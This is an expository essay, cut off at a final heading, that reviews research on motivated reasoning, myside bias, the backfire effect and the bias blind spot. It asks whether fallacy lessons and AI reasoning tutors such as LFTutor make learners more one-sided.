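# Teaching critical thinking with AI, and the risk of strengthening motivated reasoning

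## Motivated reasoning, fallacies and AI tutors

Critical thinking courses often teach students to recognise fallacies, which are common patterns of argument that give their conclusions too little support. This is meant to help students judge every argument better. But research on motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, suggests that students may use the lesson mainly against arguments they already disliked. Conversational AI systems can now give such lessons to anyone who asks, so the problem concerns software design as well as classroom teaching.

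Suppose a learner named Ruth has just studied the ad hominem fallacy, in which someone rejects a view because of a bad fact about the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of rejecting Thompson's proposal for some wetlands because police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence, even though the proposal may be very good. Now suppose Ruth's own town is arguing over a wetland that Thompson wants to build on and a man named Reed wants to protect. Ruth, who sides with Reed, reads one letter in the local paper that dismisses Thompson's plan because of the arrest and another that dismisses Reed's because wardens once caught him fishing without a permit. The letters are equally weak, but Ruth immediately labels the attack on Reed an ad hominem and finds the attack on Thompson rather persuasive.

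The letter against Thompson is an own-side argument for Ruth, because its conclusion agrees with her existing view, and the letter against Reed is an opposing-side argument. Ruth applied a standard of reasoning to the opposing-side argument but not to the own-side one, which is called selective application. It is also myside bias. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) uses that term for evaluating evidence, generating evidence and testing hypotheses in a way that favours one's prior opinions. Both terms describe behaviour, while motivated reasoning is one possible cause of that behaviour.

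People in all demographic groups display myside bias, according to the book chapter *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022). In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) pooled earlier experiments and found an average partisan bias of r = .245, where 0 means no relation between a person's political side and their judgements. American liberals (.235) and conservatives (.255) did not differ meaningfully.

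*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes two accounts of motivated reasoning that bear on what a fallacy lesson might do. In the first, motives affect how much people think, so Ruth reads the letter against Reed closely because it annoys her and skims the one she likes. In the second, motives affect how people think, so she reads both closely but applies different rules to them, perhaps telling herself that a hunting offence shows contempt for wildlife and is therefore relevant. Hutmacher and colleagues add that people generally want to see themselves as objective and so need a justification that at least resembles logic, which the name of a fallacy conveniently provides.

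Ruth's cognitive sophistication here means her measured reasoning ability, relevant knowledge and analytic habits taken together. No study measures all of it. One researcher tests skill with numbers and another tests knowledge of science, and a result for one need not hold for the other. An hour's lesson on ad hominem arguments also changes very little of what those tests measure, so it is risky to predict the effect of teaching from comparisons between more and less able people.

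### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

It is sometimes reasonable to check evidence against a belief more closely than evidence for it. Suppose Ruth has solid evidence that the wetland reduces flooding and is 95% confident that it does. She then receives two engineering reports, each of a kind that is right about such questions 80% of the time. The probability that a report denying the flood benefit is wrong is 0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or about 83%. For a report confirming the benefit, it is about 1%. If Ruth has one afternoon to look for mistakes, she should spend it on the report that contradicts her. This is Bayesian reasoning, in which a person weighs new evidence against what they already had reason to believe.

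Judging new evidence in light of a prior belief is only as justified as the belief itself. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people choose which sources to trust, so their earlier evidence may be one-sided, and reasoning correctly from it then leads to flawed conclusions. They also describe a rival standard of rationality, under which people should judge the quality of evidence in the same way whether or not they welcome its conclusion. Experiments can show which standard people follow but cannot settle which is right.

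Ruth's two letters are an easier case than the engineering reports because the fault in each is the step from premise to conclusion, which is equally bad whatever the truth about wetlands. Her prior beliefs may entitle her to keep thinking Thompson's plan is poor, and even to look harder at the letter against Reed. But they give her no reason to reach different verdicts when she has both letters in front of her and is asked whether each supports its conclusion. Matched pairs of fallacious arguments are therefore a better test of one-sidedness than surprising factual claims.

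The two examples do have to really match. Facts about a speaker can matter when the audience is relying on the speaker's word, so a learner who treats two personal attacks differently may have noticed a relevant difference between them. Philosophers also dispute the category itself, and *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* rejects the usual textbook view of personal attacks.

### What a study must control

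It is hard to show that a difference in judgement is motivated, mainly because people usually already believe what they want to be true. A preference and a prior belief therefore predict the same response to new information. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard study designs often undermine causal conclusions for this sort of reason. Druckman and McGrath similarly concluded, in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, that the large body of evidence they reviewed fits motivated reasoning no better than a theory in which citizens try to be accurate but differ over which evidence is credible.

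*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that analyse data, sets out the evidence needed for three increasingly strong claims about reasoning. The same standards suit human subjects. To show that framing has any effect, a researcher keeps the numbers the same and changes only what they are about. To show that the effect follows the reasoner's existing beliefs, the researcher needs a separate measure of those beliefs. To call the reasoning motivated, the researcher needs a record of the process, such as evidence that the reasoner searched longer after an unwelcome result.

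In *Of preferences and priors*, four studies with 4,010 participants, Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the influence of preferences (whether a person supports a policy) from that of prior beliefs (whether the person thinks it works). Some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant piece of research before learning whether its results suited their side, and their ratings served as the benchmark for participants who already knew the results. The researchers modelled preferences and prior beliefs separately and found that each biased the ratings independently of the other. This is good evidence that motivation plays some part, although Hutmacher and colleagues note that a person may hold the prior belief because of the preference, or the preference because of the belief.

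Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people received information. For a Bayesian, the order should make no difference to the final belief. But if a piece of information creates a motive, it should have more effect when it comes first, because it can then bias how people interpret the rest. In the first experiment, participants learned which party's politicians endorsed a ballot proposition, either before or after reading reasons for and against it. The endorsements influenced participants a good deal, but the order made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Participants who had to argue for the proposition were more willing to vote for it than participants who had to argue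 against it. The gap was about 7% when they learned their side after reading the information, and nearly 12% when they knew it from the start.

These results conflict less with Celniker and Ditto's than they seem to. Little and Nunnari deliberately chose propositions with supporters in both parties, so many participants may have had little at stake until they were given a side to defend. The second experiment is more worrying for teaching, because critical thinking exercises are often debates.

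Researchers testing whether a lesson makes people more one-sided can avoid part of this difficulty by randomly assigning people to take the lesson or not. Prior beliefs will then be about the same on average in both groups, so any difference in one-sidedness afterwards is an effect of the lesson. This comparison does not show whether the effect comes from motivated reasoning.

### What "backfire" can mean

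People who say that a critical thinking lesson has backfired may mean that learners never apply the skill to arguments for their own side, that they scrutinize the two sides less evenly than before, or that they come to distrust good and bad arguments alike.

Suppose that before the lesson Ruth rejects three out of ten flawed arguments for her own side and five out of ten for the opposing side. If she rejects three and eight afterwards, she has become no better at spotting flaws in her own side's arguments, and the gap has grown from two to five. If she rejects five and nine, she has improved on both sides, but the gap has still doubled to four. If she rejects nine on each side but also rejects eight out of ten sound arguments, she has become distrustful of arguments in general, which a test containing only fallacies cannot detect. The gap alone is also not enough to judge the lesson, even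 when researchers express it as a bias index (the difference in accuracy between items whose correct answer suits a person's side and items whose correct answer does not).

The outcomes also call for different teaching. A learner who applies the skill only to the opposing side's arguments needs practice applying it to arguments they like, while one who distrusts everything needs practice recognising good arguments.

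All three differ from the much better-known belief backfire effect. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) defines this effect as occurring when a correction increases belief in the misconception it is meant to correct. The famous example is a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler, in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found.

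Later studies have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people, choosing polarised topics where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that triggered it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues followed 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another over three weeks. None of their 21 false claims gained more belief after a correction than in a control group that saw no correction. The claims that most often seemed to backfire were those on which people's answers were least stable from one occasion to the next (the correlations were −.61 and −.73), which suggests that much apparent backfire is measurement noise. There may be exceptions, since Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, found mixed evidence of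 backfire when they chose scenarios that would make readers sceptical of the correction.

It is less clear how much corrections help. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin found that debunking science misinformation had an average effect of d = 0.11, about a tenth of a standard deviation and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure combined two different effects, how far a correction lowers belief and how much of the misinformation persists after it. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooling in their reply, but reported d = 0.39 for the correction effect alone. Nyhan (2021) concluded in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* that the gains from corrections often fade or are overridden by cues from politicians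 and the media.

So a teacher has little reason to fear that correcting a false belief will entrench it. But fallacy lessons may still strengthen motivated reasoning. Ruth could accept every factual correction and still spot ad hominem arguments only in letters she disagreed with.

### What an AI reasoning tutor does

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions in conversation. An AI reasoning tutor uses a language model to teach people to analyse arguments or notice biases.

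*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, an AI tutor that discusses a fallacious text with a learner who thinks the text is sound. In the paper's example, the text concludes that Person A is unfit for office because a friend of A's was involved in scandals. The argument's weak point is its unstated assumption that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate's competence. The learner defends this assumption by saying that close friends influence each other, and the tutor asks for examples in which the friend's actions directly harmed A's performance. At each turn, LFTutor looks for what is missing or faulty in the learner's argument, then uses that to decide whether to explain, ask for evidence, question an assumption or give a counterargument.

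That method can be applied to either side of politics, so it would work equally well on the letter against Thompson and the letter against Reed. But Shi and colleagues drew their texts from American presidential debates, where many learners will already favor one side, and the format has the learner defend a position against a challenger. Little and Nunnari's second experiment suggests, though only by analogy, that defending a position could itself encourage one-sided reading.

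The effect of AI tutors depends partly on how reasoning skill relates to one-sidedness, and psychologists disagree about this. Some think skill strengthens motivated reasoning, because able people are better at rationalising what they already believe. In the motivated numeracy experiment, for example, people who were good with numbers appeared more biased on politically charged data. Others think skill improves judgement of both sides, because people who reason well and look for evidence against their own views are more likely to notice flaws in either side's arguments. A third view is that one-sidedness is largely separate from skill, so a person can become a much better reasoner and remain just as partial to their own side.

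## The view that reasoning skill strengthens motivated reasoning

The sophistication effect is the claim that more knowledgeable or able people show more motivated reasoning. Its defenders expect this on the few questions where people badly want a particular answer to be true. On most questions people just want the right answer, and skill helps them find it, so defenders do not think able people are wrong more often in general.

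### Political knowledge and one-sided judgement

Taber and Lodge (2006) tested the sophistication effect as one of six hypotheses in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. They reasoned that defending a belief takes effort, so people need both a motive and the means to do it. Strong feelings about an issue give them the motive, and political knowledge gives them more facts to use against unwelcome arguments.

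They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University. Each student first answered questions about either affirmative action or gun control, then saw a grid of 16 hidden arguments on that issue and chose eight to open. Labels showed which group each argument came from, such as the National Rifle Association (NRA), and the students knew which side each group was on. Later the students switched to the other issue and rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the arguments from real interest groups and parties and edited them to be similar in length and complexity. They repeatedly asked the students to be objective and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

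Taber and Lodge measured sophistication with 17 questions about politics, such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. These questions test political knowledge, not reasoning ability. Taber and Lodge then compared the students who scored in the top third with those in the bottom third.

The most knowledgeable students chose 70–75% of the arguments they read from groups that agreed with them. Knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control, for example, opened on average six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side. The link between students' attitudes and what they chose to read was significantly stronger among knowledgeable students for both issues in both experiments.

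The argument ratings fit the hypothesis less well. Taber and Lodge calculated a coefficient for how strongly a student's prior attitude predicted which side's arguments the student rated as stronger. A coefficient of 0 means that attitude made no difference, and 0.67 means that the ratings of the strongest supporter and the strongest opponent would differ by about two thirds of the scale.

| Issue and experiment | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
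|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first experiment | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.67 |
| Affirmative action, second experiment | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.51 |
| Gun control, first experiment | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Gun control, second experiment | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.48 |

Three of the four rows show the expected pattern, though the difference for gun control in the second experiment was only marginally significant. The exception is gun control in the first experiment, where the least knowledgeable students were as biased as the most knowledgeable. Each figure is based on only 17 to 24 students, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

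Taber and Lodge also studied how the students reached their ratings. The computer secretly timed their reading, and on average they spent only a second or two longer on opposing-side arguments than on own-side ones. Knowledgeable students and those with strong attitudes spent four to seven seconds (25–50%) longer. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They mostly criticised the opposing-side arguments and supported the own-side ones, and the knowledgeable students did this more. Taber and Lodge call this extra effort to counter unwelcome arguments disconfirmation bias.

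Reading a balanced set of arguments also tended to make the knowledgeable students more extreme. Those who rated arguments about affirmative action ended up about 27% further from the middle than they began. The least knowledgeable students mostly did not polarise, but they did on this task, by about 20%.

Some of this may have been reasonable. A student who follows politics has probably met the NRA's arguments before and may have good replies to them, just as Ruth may have good reason to check a surprising engineering report more carefully. Taber and Lodge accept that people can rightly give weight to attitudes they have thought hard about. They find it harder to excuse people who avoid the other side's arguments, or two camps that move further apart after reading the same material. The students' choice of reading is harder to defend, since someone preparing to explain a controversy needs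 to know what both sides think.

Taber and Lodge found that less knowledgeable students showed less bias, but this does not mean that ignorance makes people fair. These students held opinions just as extreme as everyone else's. Taber and Lodge believed they showed less bias because they lacked the motivation and knowledge to defend their opinions.

### Knowledge of biases as ammunition

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI safety, extended this idea from political knowledge to knowledge of biases. His essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* begins with him telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. She replied that it was great and she would use it all the time.

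Yudkowsky argues that a list of biases gives people ready-made objections. Almost anyone who makes a claim might be overconfident, so a person who has learned about overconfidence can always raise it against a claim they dislike. The objection comes to mind less easily when they like the claim. He describes a man who learned that experts are often wrong, announced that he would therefore ignore them, and then trusted a long and shaky forecast of his own.

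Learning a true fact about bias can leave someone worse off than not knowing it. For example, a learner might hope that a new bus lane will shorten journeys but think it only 50% likely. One expert predicts that it will and another that it won't, and each is right about such questions 80% of the time. The predictions cancel out, so the learner should stay at 50%. The learner then hears that experts are overconfident and decides that the pessimist is probably right only 60% of the time, while still trusting the optimist at 80%. The odds that the bus lane will work are now (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7 to 1, and the learner's confidence rises to 73%. If the learner had marked both experts down to 60%, the learner's confidence would have stayed at 50%.

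Yudkowsky calls the extreme case a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that a person can raise against any argument without finding a flaw in it. He once told a man that clever people are good at defending bad conclusions. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer but did not point to any mistake. Such an objection cannot help anyone tell good arguments from bad ones, because it works equally well against both.

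The names of fallacies are usually more specific than this. Ruth can call a letter an ad hominem only if it attacks a person, so she has less freedom in using that label than the learner in the bus lane example has in using "experts are overconfident." But she still has enough freedom to apply it to the letter against Reed and not to the letter against Thompson.

Yudkowsky thinks that teachers should address this problem before anything else. He decided never to mention overconfidence to an audience without first explaining disconfirmation bias and how clever people defend bad conclusions, and he spent half an hour on these in one talk. But his own stories give little reason to think this will work. His mother had just heard the warning to be even-handed when she said how useful the lesson would be, and the man who accused him of sophisticated arguing had used the warning itself against him.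 The stories also don't show that the lessons made anyone more one-sided, since these people may have dismissed unwelcome claims just as readily before, with different excuses.

### Identity-protective cognition

Taber and Lodge trace motivated reasoning to feelings, which they think arise automatically as soon as a person encounters a political name or idea. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, explains it by what people stand to gain and lose. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues call this identity-protective cognition in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*.

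The account starts from a few factual questions where people's answers have come to signal which group they belong to, such as whether human activity is warming the planet. Such questions are rare; Americans do not divide politically over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. On questions like the one about antibiotics, Kahan and colleagues expect people with more scientific understanding to make better decisions.

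When people's opinions on a question signal which group they belong to, a mistaken belief does the individual almost no harm, because one person's vote or shopping will not change the law or the climate. Suppose a bad policy would cost someone $10,000, and the chance that their own opinion decides the matter is one in ten million. The expected cost of being wrong is then a tenth of a cent. Disagreeing with friends, colleagues or customers can do much more harm, since the person may lose their trust and even their business. It therefore makes sense for the individual to read the evidence in whatever way supports the group's position.

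Anyone can work out what their own group believes, even without skill at interpreting evidence. Skilled people face the same social pressure as everyone else, but they can also find support for the group's position in complicated evidence that most of its members could not follow. Because careful analysis is tiring, Kahan and colleagues expect skilled people to do it only when a quick look at the evidence gives an unwelcome answer, and to accept a welcome answer even if it is wrong.

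When everyone uses evidence to stay in good standing with their group, the public cannot agree on facts that matter to all of them. Kahan and colleagues compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. On this account, people are reasoning well given what they want, but the public needs them to use the evidence to find out what is true.

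One difficulty for this account is that people in experiments usually answer in private, at a computer or in an online survey, where they will not lose friends for dissenting. Kahan and colleagues can reply that they are describing a psychological defence, which need not involve conscious calculation, so people could carry the habit into settings where it brings no benefit. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because the habit should then appear whether or not anyone is watching.

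### The motivated numeracy experiment

Kahan and colleagues compared their account, identity-protective cognition, with a more familiar one, in which people disagree about scientific facts because they do not understand the science. When people look at the same numbers, those who are good with data should disagree less than others if the familiar account is right, and more if identity-protective cognition is right.

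The researchers recruited a nationally diverse sample of 1,111 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in 2013. They measured numeracy with nine problems, which test mathematical ability and the habit of thinking carefully about numbers. They combined each person's party and ideology into a scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican.

Each person then saw the results of one made-up study. In one version, medical researchers had given a new skin cream to some patients with a rash and not to others:

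| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The figure of 223 stands out because it is by far the largest in the table. Someone who looks only at the top row concludes that the cream works because about three times as many users got better as got worse. Someone who looks only at the left column concludes the same because more than twice as many users as non-users got better.

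But the two groups are different sizes, so the right comparison is between proportions. Patients who used the cream did worse, with 223 out of 298 (74.8%) getting better, compared with 107 out of 128 (83.6%) of those who did not use it.

For other participants, the researchers kept the four numbers in place and swapped the column labels. The table then showed that 74.8% of users and 83.6% of non-users got worse, so the cream helped. Two further versions compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not, using the number of cities where crime fell or rose. Swapping the labels again reversed the correct answer, so Kahan and colleagues could change which political side the data favoured without changing the difficulty of the arithmetic.

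Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When the problem was about the skin cream, numeracy helped as expected. Only 48% of people in the top half for numeracy answered correctly, but 75% of those in the top tenth did. When the problem was about the gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the cream, but a large difference to answers about guns. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model of the results to compare people who would solve three of the numeracy problems with people who would solve seven. Among the less numerate, people whose side the data favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than people whose side it contradicted. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could be anywhere from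 about 4 to 36 points.

The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer suited them. The more numerate conservative Republicans were 21 points more likely than the less numerate ones to read the data correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime, but only 3 points more likely when it showed that the ban reduced crime. For liberal Democrats, the advantage was 32 points when the data favoured gun control and 11 when it did not. Neither group's advantage on unwelcome data was statistically distinguishable from zero. On average, numeracy added about 27 points on welcome data and 7 on unwelcome data, which accounts for the 20-point increase in the gap.

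The more numerate participants were considerably better than others at reading welcome data and no worse at reading unwelcome data. Their answers were more accurate overall and also more divided by party. This resembles the first of Ruth's possible outcomes, in which she gets better at spotting flaws in the other side's arguments but not in her own side's. It doesn't support the stronger idea that skill makes people less able to see evidence against their side.

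The experiment leaves some doubt about what the numerate participants were doing. Each participant saw only one table, so Kahan and colleagues had to compare groups to infer that people used their skill selectively. They also inferred the mental process from the answers, whereas Taber and Lodge had reading times and written thoughts. They sorted people by politics without measuring what each person already believed about gun bans. The same pattern could therefore come from prior belief, if numerate people are simply better at catching a mistaken first reading when it surprises them. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, did measure prior attitudes. They found the effect when they sorted people by attitude but did not reproduce it when they sorted them by political identity.

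Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, found a similar pattern with a different measure of skill, the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem on the test has an obvious answer that is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The people who scored highest on the test were the most likely to judge evidence according to their politics. The evidence in that study did not involve numbers, so the pattern is not limited to tables of data.

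Surveys also support this view. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan notes that the people who do best on standard tests of careful reasoning are also the most divided over climate change and gun control. The surveys are weaker evidence than the experiments, because people who reason well may also read more political news and so know better what their side thinks.

### The bias blind spot

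Yudkowsky's stories are about people who notice bias in everyone but themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. To measure it, they usually describe a bias to participants, then ask them to rate how much they and the average person show it. The difference between the two ratings is the size of the blind spot.

West, Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that people with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, had larger blind spots about their own biases. So did people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and even those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's view and revise it accordingly. If skilled people believe that bias is mainly other people's problem, they may see little reason to use their skill to examine their own arguments.

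The journalist Jonah Lehrer described this study in the *New Yorker* under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A post on the forum LessWrong, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, lists several errors in his account. The most important is the suggestion that clever people are more prone to biases in general. West and colleagues had written that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability and presented the blind spot as an exception.

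So able people may have larger blind spots because they really are less biased than average and know it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. They also replaced the self-reported SAT scores used in the earlier study with a proper test of cognitive ability. In two experiments with 1,057 people in total, those with higher ability again tended to have larger blind spots. The correlation was .20 in both experiments, so ability accounted for about 4% of the variation in blind spot size.

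The second experiment also measured six biases directly. More able participants showed less of three of them, but this did not explain their larger blind spots. West and colleagues had likewise found that people with larger blind spots were generally no less biased than others. So able people's favourable ratings of themselves do not seem to come from correctly noticing that they are less biased.

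Other results from Mandel and colleagues make the link between ability and the blind spot look less solid. In the first experiment, more able participants rated themselves as less biased than others rated themselves, but their ratings of the average person were about the same as everyone else's. In the second, their self-ratings were about the same as other participants', but they rated the average person as more biased. The correlation between ability and the blind spot was identical in both experiments but seems to have come from different ratings, so it is hard to base a theory of able people's self-image on it.

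Mandel and colleagues also suspect that the blind spot partly results from how researchers ask about it. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, and moments later they are asked whether the average person shows it. Most reasonably say yes, but they have no such information about themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated other people's bias above the middle of the scale, while only 50% rated their own that high. The description they had just read could explain much of this difference. It is less clear why the difference should be larger in abler people, unless perhaps they pay more attention to the description.

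Even a genuine blind spot would be only indirect evidence for the sophistication effect. The questions are about biases in general, and a person could think well of themselves and still judge Ruth's two letters by the same standard.

### From differences in ability to the effects of teaching

All of this research compares people who already differed in knowledge or ability. Taber and Lodge point out that they measured sophistication rather than manipulating it, so their study is not a true experiment on that question. The students who could answer 17 questions about politics probably cared more about politics than those who could not, and may have been more one-sided for that reason. Kahan and colleagues randomly assigned whether people read about guns or skin cream, but could not assign how numerate they were.

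Kahan and colleagues consider critical reasoning well worth teaching, but do not expect it to end disputes over facts that have become tied to people's identities. In their view, only breaking that tie will end such disputes. Their claim is more cautious than Yudkowsky's warning, since a lesson can fail to settle public disputes without making anyone more one-sided. They also allow that some habits of mind may protect people against motivated reasoning, although they suspect that these are uncommon and distinct from numeracy.

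The motivated numeracy results can predict the effect of a course only if numeracy itself causes the wider partisan gap, and if the numeracy people gain from a course works in the same way as the numeracy they have built up over a lifetime. Under those assumptions, a course that raised someone from three correct answers to seven would widen their partisan gap from 25 points to 45. None of these researchers taught their participants to reason better and then checked whether they had become more one-sided, so training experiments have to test this.

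## The view that reasoning skill improves judgement on both sides

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study why people believe false news, think that people misjudge political claims mainly because they do not think about them enough. On this view, someone who reasons more carefully will judge claims from both sides better. In *Why Do People Fall for Fake News* (2022), they therefore recommend teaching people to think more critically. Yudkowsky, by contrast, worried that lessons on bias would give people new ways to dismiss whatever they disliked.

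Pennycook and Rand accept that partisanship sometimes distorts reasoning, but they disagree with Kahan about whether skill makes the distortion worse. If Kahan is right, skilled reasoners should be more likely than others to believe a false story that flatters their party, because they can think of more reasons to believe it. Pennycook and Rand expect them to be less likely to.

### Reasoning skill and false headlines

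Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased*, tested these predictions in two studies with 3,446 people recruited online. In the first study, in January 2017, 802 Americans rated the accuracy of 30 headlines, half of them real and half fabricated. A third of the headlines suited Democrats, a third suited Republicans and the rest were not political. One of the fabricated headlines said that Hillary Clinton had been drunk on election night. Participants then took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat and ball problem.

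The table shows how test scores correlated with belief in the false political headlines and with the ability to tell real headlines from false ones.

| Participants and headlines | Belief in false headlines | Telling real from false |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, pro-Democratic headlines | −.25 | .28 |
| Clinton supporters, pro-Republican headlines | −.16 | .10 |
| Trump supporters, pro-Republican headlines | −.08 (not significant) | .20 |
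| Trump supporters, pro-Democratic headlines | −.12 | .23 |

If Kahan is right, the numbers in the first column should be positive when the headlines suit the participants' own side. Both are negative, although the one for Trump supporters is too close to zero to mean much. In every row, people with higher scores were also better at telling real headlines from false ones. This result held when Pennycook and Rand left out headlines that participants recognised, so having seen the stories before does not alone explain it.

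The fabricated headlines were a fairly easy test of Pennycook and Rand's account, because many were so implausible that a moment's thought was often enough to reject them. When the evidence is complicated, as it was in Kahan's gun control problem, a clever partisan can find more ways to defend the conclusion they prefer.

A person can also be good at telling real headlines from false ones and still favour their own side. Suppose someone rates the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 4, giving the other side's real headlines a 3 and its false ones a 2, and their own side's 3.5 and 2.5. They separate real from false equally well for both sides, but are more willing to believe a falsehood that suits them. Pennycook and Rand found that participants were better at separating real from false when the headlines suited their own side, and took this as evidence against motivated reasoning in general. But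 as the example shows, such a result is compatible with a good deal of bias.

The same pattern appears in beliefs about science. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* reports surprisingly little disagreement between the parties on many of the controversial scientific issues it covers. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to accept the scientific position, and there was only weak evidence that reasoning ability increased disagreement between partisans.

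### Loyalty or prior belief

Pennycook and Rand also question whether the earlier experiments measured group loyalty. With Ben Tappin, they point out that members of different parties usually hold different factual beliefs, so a result that suits Democrats also tends to match what they already believed.

People reason differently about surprising information even when it is not political. If skilled reasoners are simply better at checking results that surprise them, they would look like the most loyal partisans even if they did not care about their party.

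To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure both party and belief. If a Democrat doubts that gun bans reduce crime, for example, party loyalty should push her towards reading the table as evidence for gun control, while her prior belief should push her the other way. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) used this approach in three studies, reported in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. When they statistically controlled for prior beliefs, political identity still affected people's reasoning, but it affected sophisticated people no more than others. Prior beliefs did have a larger effect on sophisticated people, fairly consistently across the studies.

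Yu and Opfer found the motivated numeracy pattern only when they sorted people by prior attitude, and it then appeared in the skin cream problem as well as the gun control one. Opinions about a skin cream don't threaten friendships, so group loyalty is an unlikely explanation. But Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis in advance, and their participants got only 49.9% of the problems right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

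Kahan's reply to this objection, quoted in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), is that loyalty may cause both a person's prior belief and their reading of new evidence. A Democrat, for example, may think gun bans work because her friends do. If researchers hold that belief constant, they also remove part of the influence of loyalty. This is a fair point, and it means that Tappin and colleagues cannot rule out an indirect role for loyalty. But it does not explain why sophistication did not strengthen the remaining direct effect.

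Participants only had to say what the table showed, so even a well-founded prior belief should not affect their answers to the table problems. But people find it hard to set their beliefs aside. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which prior beliefs influenced people's judgements of political arguments more than the arguments' quality did.

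### Updating beliefs correctly

If prior beliefs are a legitimate part of reasoning, a better test is whether people change them by the right amount. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand ran such a test. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each estimate, they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two times out of three. Later they judged all the statements again.

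The correct updated judgement can be calculated from the first judgement and the reliability of the signal. For example, someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true and then sees TRUE from a signal that is right two-thirds of the time should move to (0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3), or 75%. If they move to 80%, they have moved five points too far. A biased person would move too far when the signal suited their party and not far enough when it did not.

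People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test generally ended up closer to the correct answer, and they were near it whether or not the signal suited their party. Low scorers moved too little towards welcome signals and too far towards unwelcome ones, as if they were biased against their own party. High scorers therefore moved further than low scorers when the signal suited their party and less far when it didn't, a statistically significant difference. Without a correct answer to compare them with, a researcher could easily have concluded that reasoning ability makes people more partisan.

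This experiment has its own weakness, because a single word gives a clever person nothing to argue with. Taber and Lodge's students read whole arguments and could look for faults in the ones they disliked. But students who harshly criticise an unwelcome argument may still learn from it. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, in which women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than others of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but still became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

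### The 2023 replication

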